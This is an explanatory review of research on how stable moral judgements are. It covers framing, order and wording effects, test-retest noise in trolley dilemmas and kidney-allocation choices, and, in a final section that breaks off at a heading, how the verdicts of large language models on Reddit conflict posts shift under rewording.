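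Leloup and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in everyday stories. In one, Steve puts a heavy box on a shelf above Nathan, and versions differ in whether Steve expects the shelf to break and whether it does. People's answers about how much punishment the act deserved changed when they were first asked how wrong it was, but their answers about wrongness did not change when they were asked about punishment first. The order of facts within a story also had a small effect. When Steve intended harm, people gave him an average of 3.86 punishment tokens out of 6 if they learned of his intention last, and 3.74 if they learned of it before the outcome.

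The order of cases can also affect which principles people endorse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, summarise their 2012 experiment, which included trolley problems. People rated the lever case about half a point worse on a seven-point scale when it came after a case like the footbridge, so they were more likely to treat the two cases alike. At the end, they said whether killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect, which is the distinction behind the principle of double effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who saw the side-effect cases first said that it is worse, compared with 46% of those who saw the other cases first. The difference was not significant among other academics.

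Some of the philosophers apparently chose their principle to fit the verdicts they had just given, and those verdicts depended partly on the order of the questions. This complicates the idea that people's verdicts come from principles they already hold.

### Philosophers' verdicts

In a 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers, who know the cases and study arguments for a living, resist these effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged the lever case and either a push or a trapdoor case, in random order, and then two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about lives saved and the other about deaths. Half were also told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

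The philosophers showed substantial framing and order effects, no smaller than those of the other academics. The effects were also no smaller among participants who knew the cases, called themselves experts on them, or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. The fifteen-second delay didn't reduce the effects either, but such a short delay shows little about what an afternoon of thought would do. The result for people with stable opinions is more surprising, since many of them had presumably done their thinking years earlier.

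Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested expert ethicists and laypeople on five biases. In one scenario, Carl stands on a pier and sees a shark swimming towards five swimmers. He can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, in a sentence that ended by mentioning either the five people saved or the fisherman killed. The other scenarios tested:

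- saved-or-killed framing, in a version of the disease problem;
- mental accounting, which is a tendency to treat equal gains or losses differently depending on how we group them;
- the perspective from which the scenario describes the act;
- the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior third option changes people's choice between the other two.

With all five combined, the framing affected both groups. The effect looked larger among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Taken individually, only the framing of the disease problem significantly affected the ethicists, while laypeople were also affected by the wording of the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann took this to show that philosophers have a real advantage in some cases. In reply to a reader's question, however, they accepted that the shark result would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple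 tests. They argue that, in any case, nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases the ethicists would resist.

### The wording of the question and the task

Researchers use different words when they ask people for moral judgements. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people about 15 cases using the word "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than to call it forbidden or blameworthy. Two studies can therefore report different levels of condemnation simply because one used "wrong" and the other used "forbidden".

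Changing the task can reverse which of two acts people judge to be worse. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with a total of 719 participants. The studies compared directly killing one person to save many others with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they saw one act at a time, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw the two together. This happened whether different groups or the same people did the two tasks.

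Landy and colleagues also used a task called matching, in which a respondent typically fills in the number that would make two options equally good. Suppose an indirect killing saves 5 people, and a respondent says a direct killing would have to save 40 to be as acceptable. Her answer implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is better than the indirect one. But she may still pick the indirect killing when asked to choose between the two. In the three studies that used matching, people judged the direct killing to be better more often when matching than when choosing or rating. The tendency to reverse judgements between tasks was correlated with how far people trust their intuitions.

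These results support the view, which Landy and colleagues favour, that people sometimes construct a moral judgement on the spot to suit the task. If they do, their answers may not reflect a fixed ranking of the two acts. People could still have a looser kind of competence, in which they care consistently about how many people survive and how directly the agent kills. The weight they give each consideration would then change between tasks. For example, a task that requires a numerical answer could draw attention to the numbers. A theory of competence meant to predict verdicts would have to specify which weights are the person's own.

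### How many people change their verdicts

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, so we shouldn't trust them without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replied that their reliability depends on how often the frame determines the verdict, meaning that the person would have given an inconsistent verdict under a different frame. She estimated this from the difference between groups given different frames. If 90% of people call an act right under one description and 20% do under another, then by her estimate the frame determines about 70% of their verdicts.

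Demaree-Cotton applied this method to published experiments, mostly on order effects. In the thirty significant effects she found, the gap averaged 20 percentage points, so she estimated that about 80% of verdicts would have been the same in either frame. The 20% figure is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had given as an example of too much unreliability. She also expects smaller effects on everyday moral questions, because people have stronger opinions about them than about trolley problems.

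However, a gap between two groups shows only the net change. Suppose we could ask 100 people about the lever case under both descriptions, without either answer influencing the other. Sixty say pulling the lever is permissible when we mention the five saved, and forty say so when we mention the one killed. Either of the populations below would give that result.

| Verdict on pulling the lever | Population A | Population B |
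|---|---|---|
| Permissible under both descriptions | 40 | 15 |
| Permissible only when we mention the five saved | 20 | 45 |
| Permissible only when we mention the one killed | 0 | 25 |
| Wrong under both descriptions | 40 | 15 |
| **People whose verdict changes** | **20** | **70** |

An experiment that gives each description to a separate group cannot measure how many people would change their verdict. If 60% give a particular verdict under one description and 40% give it under the other, anywhere from 20 to 100 of every 100 people could change. Demaree-Cotton's method always gives the minimum, because it assumes that nobody moves against the general trend. Her 80% is therefore an upper limit on the share of verdicts that stay the same under reframing in these experiments. But she left non-significant effects out of the average, which makes moral judgement in general look less stable than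 it may be.

McDonald and colleagues also reject her inference from groups to individuals. In an earlier paper, *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues criticised similar estimates by another philosopher, Joshua May. They argued that framing effects would be a problem for moral beliefs even if May's estimates were correct.

Demaree-Cotton's figure can still be useful. Mentioning the man's death seems unlikely to have made 25 people in population B more willing to kill him, so many of them may have answered more or less at random. Random changes in both directions tend to cancel out in a group average, so the gap may be a fair measure of the frame's effect. But random changes still matter to anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular verdict.

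The averages also don't show who is affected. Demaree-Cotton points out that a 20% rate could mean that everyone has a one-in-five chance of being swayed on each occasion, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. In the first case, a hospital surveying the public about kidneys could ask each person several versions of a question and average the answers. In the second, averaging would still leave a fifth of people with no consistent view to report, because their answers always follow the wording.

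To settle such questions, researchers have to give the same people both versions. Only 19 of the 109 articles in McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis did this. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did so for four types of framing effect, because they thought comparisons between groups could not establish the extent of the effects. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements, a more limited claim than Sinnott-Armstrong's original one about moral intuitions in general.

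*Fallible but improvable* (2026), a larger study, found that people are often inconsistent, but usually by a modest amount. In its experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In 62% of the pairs, the same person gave the two cases different ratings. That is much higher than Demaree-Cotton's 20%, but the study counted any difference as an inconsistency. The two ratings were about one point apart on average, or 1.7 points among the pairs with different ratings. At least a third or so of the inconsistent pairs must have differed by a single point, which might only mean that someone disapproved of one case slightly more strongly than the other. Some of the differences would probably have appeared even if people had rated the same case twice.

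### Changes in the strength of a judgement

Small shifts like these could matter even if nobody switches sides. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) grants for the sake of argument that most verdicts stay the same when a case is reframed, but argues that framing still creates a problem by changing how strongly people hold them. He imagines John and Jane, who both think that claiming benefits without a legal entitlement is wrong and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first principle and Jane about the second. They give the same verdicts but are likely to design very different benefits systems.

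The same would be true of the kidney survey if it asked people to rate how unfair each decision was. A description that made people feel more strongly about age could increase the weight of age in the hospital's rule without changing anyone's view of which patient should get the kidney.

Andow has less evidence that framing actually changes the strength of a verdict without reversing it. His largest effect, d = 0.95, comes from a 2012 study by Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel with only 25 people in each group. Their average rating of diverting the trolley was 4.08 out of 6 when a series of cases began with the most acceptable one, and 2.68 when it began with the least acceptable. Since the midpoint of the scale is 3.5, many people in the two groups probably gave opposite verdicts. Demaree-Cotton reports that the share who thought the agent shouldn't divert the trolley rose from 32% to 68%. Because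 the verdicts themselves differed so much, the study can't show how much framing changes the strength of a verdict that stays the same.

Andow is more convincing when he distinguishes consistency from reliability. Someone who gives the same answer in every frame could be wrong every time. The 80% figure measures how stable verdicts are, and we would need an independent way to identify correct answers to know how many of the stable ones are correct.

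### Whether every change is an error

A changed verdict shows an error only if both versions of the question have the same correct answer, which is doubtful for some of the effects above. For example, an act can be wrong without being blameworthy if the agent has a good excuse, so people who answer differently when O'Hara and colleagues replace "wrong" with "blameworthy" may be right both times.

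Changing the person in a story might also matter morally. In a 2008 experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, 65% of people called it permissible to divert a trolley when the story put "you" at the switch, but 90% did when it was "John". Sinnott-Armstrong counts this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because people know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about John's. Horvath and Wiegmann, however, found no significant effect of this kind in either laypeople or ethicists, and think it probably doesn't exist.

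Descriptions that look equivalent can convey different information. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. The certain option would then be better in the first version, and people would be right to prefer it there. Adding the word "exactly" to both versions would test this explanation. If people had been responding sensibly to an ambiguity, the difference between their choices in the two versions should disappear, so the explanation would fail if the difference persisted.

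A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's article similarly suggested that, in the shark case, the word "killed" might hint that Carl intends to kill the fisherman, and acts with that intention are usually wrong. Horvath and Wiegmann replied that nothing in the story indicates such an intention, but agreed that people may be using a rule of thumb that works well elsewhere. If so, their verdict about Carl could be mistaken even though the rule is sensible.

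McDonald and colleagues regard such arguments as controversial and think defenders of moral intuition have to make them case by case. They also point out that verdicts that change between equivalent frames would still be unreliable. That seems right, but it leaves open how many of the frames in their meta-analysis seem equivalent to readers.

The task effects can be divided in a similar way. A person who sees only one act can't easily tell whether the number of people it saves is large or small. A second act gives her a comparison, so a different verdict could be better informed. This defence doesn't work for the difference between matching, where the respondent fills in a number, and choice, where she picks an option. She sees both acts in either task, so no new fact explains why the direct killing should look better in matching than in choice.

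### Order effects and consistency reasoning

The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell interpret order effects more favourably. They think that people engage in *consistency reasoning*, in which they notice that two cases are alike in every way that matters to them and revise the less tenable verdict. On this view, people who have just refused to push the man have a reason to condemn pulling the lever as well, and people who saw the lever case first didn't have that reason yet.

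This interpretation can also explain why the effect runs in one direction. People feel more sure about the footbridge than about the lever, so when the two verdicts conflict, they change the one about the lever. If the lever comes first, they have already approved of pulling it by the time they notice the conflict, and most experiments don't let them go back and revise their answer.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that the experiments don't support Kumar and Campbell's appeal to consistency reasoning. Kumar and Campbell cite three papers, including the two by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, and none of them tested for consistency reasoning. The same results could arise if the causal structure that stands out in one case carries over to the next, as Wiegmann and Waldmann propose, or if people treat the earlier case as new evidence and update their beliefs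 by different amounts. Rehren and Blunden also think the effects are too small to explain the large changes in moral belief that interest Kumar and Campbell, such as the rejection of slavery. This objection matters for a theory of moral progress, but a half-point shift could still result from reasoning.

Familiarity with the trolley cases did not reduce the order effect among the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment. Most philosophers have known both cases since they were students and have had years to notice any similarity, so seeing the footbridge case first should give them no new reason to condemn pulling the lever. Someone defending the order effect as reasonable could say that seeing the footbridge case first makes the comparison more vivid. But then the verdict depends on what a person happens to have in mind, which is close to what people mean by a performance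 error.

Better evidence for consistency reasoning comes from experiments that show people both cases at once. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) found that people who considered the trolley and footbridge problems together, instead of separately, tended to reject the distinction between intended and incidental harm and to judge more consistently. In some cases they did so by adopting the utilitarian view that only the consequences matter.

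In the experiment in *Fallible but improvable*, participants judged the five pairs of cases a second time. One group saw the cases on separate screens as before, another saw each pair together, and a third also saw their earlier ratings and had to say whether these were consistent. The researchers scored each person's inconsistency by adding up the differences between ratings within the five pairs, so scores could range from 0 (complete consistency) to 25.

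| Second round | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 |
| Each pair together | 5.10 | 2.98 |
| Together, with a question about consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 |

Seeing the cases together reduced inconsistency significantly more than seeing them separately a second time. Part of this effect may occur because participants who see two similar cases on one screen infer that the experimenter wants similar answers. But if participants were mainly trying to please the experimenter, we would expect asking them directly about consistency to have a strong effect, and the researchers found that it did not significantly reduce inconsistency further.

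So people seem to treat like cases alike when they can easily compare them. This supports the psychological part of Kumar and Campbell's theory, but it doesn't show that people reason the same way when they see one case after another and can't change their first answer. Even among people who saw the cases together, about a third of the inconsistent pairs ended up at least as far apart as before, and across the study some people who acknowledged an inconsistency still left it in place.

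## What happens when people are asked the same moral question again

People sometimes change their verdict on a moral question even when the wording and the order of the cases stay the same. The rate at which they do this is the *noise floor*. Psychologists estimate it by measuring *test-retest stability*, the degree to which a person gives the same answer to the same question at different times. The noise floor affects how we should read the framing experiments. If 20% of people change their verdict after reading a new description of a case, but 14% change it after rereading the original, the new description may account for only a small part of the 20%.

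### Six dilemmas, a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which somebody could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so an order effect can't explain the changes in their ratings. Only the characters' names changed, to make the stories harder to recognise.

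| Dilemma | Correlation between first and second ratings | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| **Overall** | **0.66** | **49%** | **14%** |

About half the ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points. In 14% of cases, a person switched between saying that somebody should do the act and saying that they should not. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

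The correlation is the usual measure of test-retest stability, and psychologists usually treat 0.70 or more as adequate. But it depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how much each person changes. The transplant case had the fewest changes but a below-average correlation, probably because most people gave it similar ratings, which left few differences between people to reproduce in the second round.

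Few of the reversals can have come from people whose ratings stayed near the midpoint. Moving from 3 to 5 is a reversal of only two points, but the average reversal was 3.56 points, and 4.55 in the transplant case. Some of the people who reversed may have misread the scale, on which a low number meant approval.

The reversals were also spread across many participants, rather than coming mostly from a few careless ones. Of the 288 people, 46% reversed none of their six verdicts, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two and about 5% reversed more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each verdict, we would expect about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%, which is fairly close.

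Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to trolley-style dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to two questionnaires about general moral views, even though the dilemmas are strange and deliberately difficult. People do seem to hold more firmly to opinions they regard as moral, however. Luttrell and Togans (2020) ran five studies of attitudes to 19 topics, with two days to two months between ratings. In one, 454 students rated alcohol twice. Among those who strongly connected their opinion with their moral beliefs, an extra point on the first rating went with an extra 0.83 of a point on the second, compared with 0.67 among those who made less of a connection. In four of the five studies, the difference remained after they controlled for other features of the attitude, such as how certain people were. These were opinions about topics,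 though, and someone with a lasting moral objection to alcohol could still waver over whether a particular host should serve it.

### Whether people had changed their minds for reasons

A person who changes a verdict after thinking about it has not necessarily made an error either time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore invited their participants to a third round, again after six to eight days, and analysed the answers of 241 of them. They looked for reasoned changes of mind in three ways.

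When asked directly, nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between rounds, but only 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. This 16% accounted for about 17% of the changed ratings and 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds, so they changed their answers about as often as everyone else did. However, people are often wrong about why they judge as they do, and some may have forgotten that they changed their mind.

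The second check was whether reflective people changed their ratings more often, as they should have if reasons caused most of the changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how open people were to evidence against their views, how much they enjoyed thinking, and how well they resisted tempting wrong answers to short mathematical problems. None of these predicted whether a rating would change, but people who enjoyed thinking reversed their judgements slightly more often, and people who did well on the problems did so slightly less often. The questionnaire about enjoying thinking was unreliable in this sample, so its result means little.

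The third check was whether changes lasted, as they normally should when an argument has persuaded someone. People who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it again, with odds 4.94 times as high. For any change of rating, the odds were 3.11 times as high.

### Errors around a fixed view

A simple model can reproduce this pattern. Suppose that everybody has a fixed leaning on each dilemma, for or against the act, and that each answer departs from it with probability e, independently of the other answers. Two answers differ when exactly one of them departs. The first departs and the second does not with probability e(1 − e), and the opposite is equally likely, so

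probability that two answers differ = 2e(1 − e).

If we ignore the midpoint and assume that 14% of verdicts change from one week to the next, then e, the chance that an answer departs from the person's leaning, is about 7.6%. A single answer would still match that leaning 92% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers would do better, because it is wrong only if at least two of them depart from the leaning, which has probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 1.6%.

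People who changed their answer once were more likely to change it again, which the model predicts even though it treats errors as independent. If a person's first two answers differ, one of them departed from the person's leaning, and it is equally likely to have been either. The third answer will probably follow the leaning, which means another change if the second answer was the departure, but no change if the first was. Overall, exactly half of these people change again, whatever the value of e. Among people whose first two answers agree, only about 8% change next time, so the odds of changing are about 11 times as high for those who have already changed.

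The reported figure of 4.94 is lower. If it were a raw ratio, about a third of the people who reversed a verdict would have reversed it again, rather than half, so some changes of mind could have been lasting. The comparison is rough, because the figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, and because some people moved to the midpoint in the third round. Still, if nearly all the reversals had been lasting, people who had reversed once would not have been so much more likely to reverse again.

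Sociologists have compared the same two explanations over years rather than weeks. Either people have settled dispositions and temporary influences push their answers around a fixed baseline, or they actively update their views and the changes last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested both explanations on 183 attitudes and behaviours from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans repeatedly. The results were complex but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied another method to more than 500 questions and found stronger evidence for settled dispositions. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that longer-running surveys increasingly find changes after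 major life transitions. A person's baseline could therefore be steady for most purposes but still move after an event such as becoming a parent.

The weaker part of the simple model is its assumption that e is the same for everyone and every case. Suppose instead that 72 people in 100 have a settled view of a dilemma and always give it, while the other 28 have no view and answer as if tossing a coin. Half of those 28 would change their verdict when asked again, so 14 people in 100 would change, as before. But asking more often would no longer help. If we took the majority of three answers from each person and then repeated the exercise, the two majorities would differ for about 3 people in 100 under the simple model and for 14 in 100 under this one.

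Researchers can't distinguish these populations by asking each person the question twice. Asking a third time doesn't help either, because in both populations, half of those who change their answer the second time will change it again the third time. They have to ask the same people the same question many times.

### The same kidney decision in ten sessions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked participants the same questions about who should get a kidney. Participants compared 60 pairs of invented patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their features varied. The first study described patients by four features and kept 19 participants for analysis. The second used five features, kept 52 participants, and showed its six repeated pairs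 twice in every session.

For each repeated pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues calculated how often a person made their usual choice. Somebody who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 presentations is 80% stable, and the minimum is 50%. On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people were about 99% stable. In one such pair, the two patients had waited equally long, but the first would gain more years of life, had a dependant, could work afterwards and was less obese. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual choice 10 to 18% of the time on average, though their figures for individual pairs range only from about 10 to 14%.

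These percentages measure how often people departed from their usual answer, which corresponds to e, while the 14% figure for the dilemmas measures how often two answers disagreed, so the two are not directly comparable. Somebody who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give different answers on about 24% of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.24). The controversial kidney decisions were therefore probably less stable than the verdicts in the dilemmas. One reason may be that participants had to choose a patient and could not answer "Neither".

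Individual participants' stability varied far too much for a single error rate to explain. On one controversial pair, where average stability was 86%, 20 people chose the same patient every time, while four split their choices almost evenly. If everyone had departed from their usual choice 14% of the time, a person who saw the pair 20 times would have had about a 5% chance of choosing the same patient every time and about a one in a thousand chance of stability below 60%. The real population seems to lie between the two imaginary ones, with some people who have a firm view of a given pair, some who have hardly any, and many in between.

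Carelessness doesn't explain much of the instability. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. For one controversial pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. The number of features to compare doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because one pair that differed in all five features had 99% stability.

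The best explanation Boerstler and colleagues found was that people waver over close calls. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, added up the weights for each patient, and took the difference between the two totals. On controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the difference was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. This is somewhat circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs also helped determine the weights. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later study with a similar design, estimated the weights only from pairs that were not repeated, and still found that people were less stable on pairs that were close for them.

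If instability comes from close calls, it needn't count against competence. A person may weigh the patients' features in the same way every time, find two patients about equal, and pick one arbitrarily. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person's strategy is consistent even though their answers change. But close calls are also the most informative questions in a survey like this. Everyone prefers a patient who will gain more years and is better off in other ways, so the easy pairs reveal little about how many years of life a person thinks a dependant is worth. To learn that, a researcher has to ask about nearly balanced pairs, where the answers are least reliable.

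### Stable answers and stable rules

Participants could also have changed how they weighed the features. To check for this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models trained on two sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, but these were trained on all of each person's sessions and so were probably more accurate. With equally accurate models, the gap would probably be larger.

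A model based on 60 answers only approximates how a person decides, so two such models would differ even if the person never changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by applying an invented rule that always chose the patient who had waited longer and used other features only to break ties. Models of that rule from different sessions agreed on about 89% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues took the difference between 89% and 80% as evidence that participants had changed the way they decided. The difference might also come from noise alone, because participants were inconsistent on close calls and the invented rule was not. A better baseline would be a fixed rule with as many random departures as the participants made.

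Keswani and colleagues studied both kinds of stability in a larger sample. They analysed 404 people who completed between three and five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons of patients described by eight features, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The study uses two measures:

- *Response stability* is the measure that Boerstler and colleagues used for repeated pairs, on a scale from 0.5 to 1.
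- *Model stability* is the agreement between models trained on two of a person's sessions, after correcting for chance. If the models agree on a share p of comparisons and would agree on a share c by chance, it equals (p − c) / (1 − c). For example, 85% agreement where chance would give 50% is a model stability of 0.7.

People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These figures somewhat understate the instability, because the "usual" answer is whichever one a person gave more often. A participant who saw a comparison six times and chose at random each time would give their "usual" answer about 66% of the time on average, not 50%.

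Model stability was slightly lower when sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. The correlation is small, but it is better evidence of real change than the gap between 89% and 80%, because independent errors around a fixed rule would make two sessions differ by the same amount whether they were two days apart or eight.

Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

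| Answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They began with a fairly simple rule and relied increasingly on its most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They began with a more complex rule and simplified it in a similar way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout and changed little |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features, and the relative weights of these changed considerably |

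The 49 people in the second row kept giving the same answers to the repeated comparisons while their rule apparently became simpler, so a researcher who looked only at those six comparisons would have called them stable. The 55 in the third row are more like the person who weighs things consistently but wavers over close calls. Many people must have been near the median on one measure or the other, though, so the groups are less distinct than they look in the table.

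None of these patterns shows whether people changed their minds for good reasons. Participants who simplified their rule may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired of comparing eight features. The last group may have judged each case on its merits or answered partly at random, and its members did answer faster than the 55 people with stable rules. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish such explanations by looking at choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons. A further question is which of a person's successive views a system should then follow.

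Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on some of their answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on answers from all the participants. The gap was only 5 points with GPT-2, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

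Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse over time. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on a single session and tested it on later ones. For three of the four sessions used for training, the network's error rate rose significantly as the person answered more questions. Random errors can explain why these people were hard to predict, but not why the predictions became less accurate, unless the people also became more erratic. Some of them were probably changing how they decided.

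### How noise limits agreement with any other source

Even a perfect account of what people think could not predict all their answers. Suppose that each rating is a person's settled view plus independent noise, and that settled views account for a share R of the variance in ratings. The correlation between two rounds of ratings is then R, because only the settled views carry over. The correlation between settled views and one round of ratings is √R, because only one of the two contains noise. The average correlation between rounds for the dilemmas is 0.66, so predictions that matched everyone's settled view exactly would correlate with their ratings at √0.66, or about 0.81.

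If the predictor is noisy too, the limit is lower. A language model whose ratings had a reliability of 0.8 could reach a correlation of at most √(0.66 × 0.8), or about 0.73. A correlation of 0.65 with people's ratings might therefore look mediocre but be close to the maximum.

The same applies to simple verdicts. If people depart from their leaning 7.6% of the time, a model that perfectly predicts their leanings would match 92% of their answers. People match their own earlier answers only 86% of the time. So a model could agree with a person's answers more often than the person does, just because it makes fewer random errors.

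The figure of 0.81 is approximate. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.72 for the correlation, which puts the limit between 0.76 and 0.85. In the third round, the correlation with the previous round was 0.74, which would raise the limit to 0.86. Perhaps people had settled into their views by then, or remembered their answers.

The limit also assumes that the predictor doesn't share people's errors and that people's views don't change between rounds. If some participants did change their minds during the week, 0.66 understates how well their ratings reflected what they thought on the day, and a predictor with up-to-date information could exceed 0.81. Participants also saw the dilemmas in the same wording and order both times, so any framing or order effect that was the same in both rounds counts as part of their settled view. A model that responded to the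 wording as people do would therefore agree with them more closely.

Averages are more reliable than single ratings. By a standard formula, the average of three ratings by the same person would have a reliability of about 0.85, which raises the limit on a model's correlation with it to 0.92. Averages over many people can be more reliable still. If individual ratings of a case have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 100 people's ratings has a standard error of only 0.2. A model's predictions could then correlate at 0.95 with average ratings across a range of cases without exceeding the limit. That would show that the model can tell which acts people in general consider worse, but it could still be poor at predicting what a particular person will say.

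Averaging doesn't remove every effect of noise on a choice between two options. Suppose that 60% of people lean towards patient A and that everybody departs from their leaning 14% of the time. More people will switch away from A than towards it, because more people lean towards A to begin with, so the survey will show about 57% for A however many people take part. The majority still matches people's leanings in this case, but it can reverse if one side is less sure than the other. Suppose that 52% lean towards A but find it a close call and depart from their leaning 20% of the time, while the 48% who lean towards B depart only 5% of the time. The survey will then show 44% for A.

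## What changes a language model's moral verdict

Language models can also give different verdicts when asked about the same case repeatedly. To compare this variation with the effect of rewording a case, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers decide who was in the wrong.

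GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged every post. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the posts in 11 ways, and the four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten versions.

### How consistent the models were to begin with

Each model judged the unaltered posts three times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floor is the share of posts on which the three verdicts were not all the same. It ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.4, and a higher temperature would probably have raised these figures.

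For 200 of the posts, they also collected 15 verdicts from each model and calculated the *normalised entropy*, a measure of how widely the verdicts spread across the categories:

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of categories, here five, and pₖ is the share of verdicts in category k. The result is 0 if all the verdicts are the same and 1 if they are spread evenly over all five. Suppose a model blames the other party in 12 of 15 verdicts and blames no one in the remaining 3. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the sum is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Dividing by ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and changing the sign gives 0.31. If 14 of the 15 verdicts agree and one differs, the result is 0.15, which is close to DeepSeek's average of 0.157. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043.

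Models were more likely to change their verdict on a rewritten post if their verdicts on the original had high entropy. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71. People's choices in the kidney experiments were likewise least stable when they saw the two patients as nearly equal. But even at a low entropy of about 0.05, the fitted model predicted that 15 to 25% of verdicts would change when the post was rewritten.

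The table shows how often verdicts changed. The first three changes are to the posts and the last three are to the instructions.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise floor) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Small edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Viewpoint | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
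| Persuasion | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions in a separate message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |

### Small edits and changes of viewpoint

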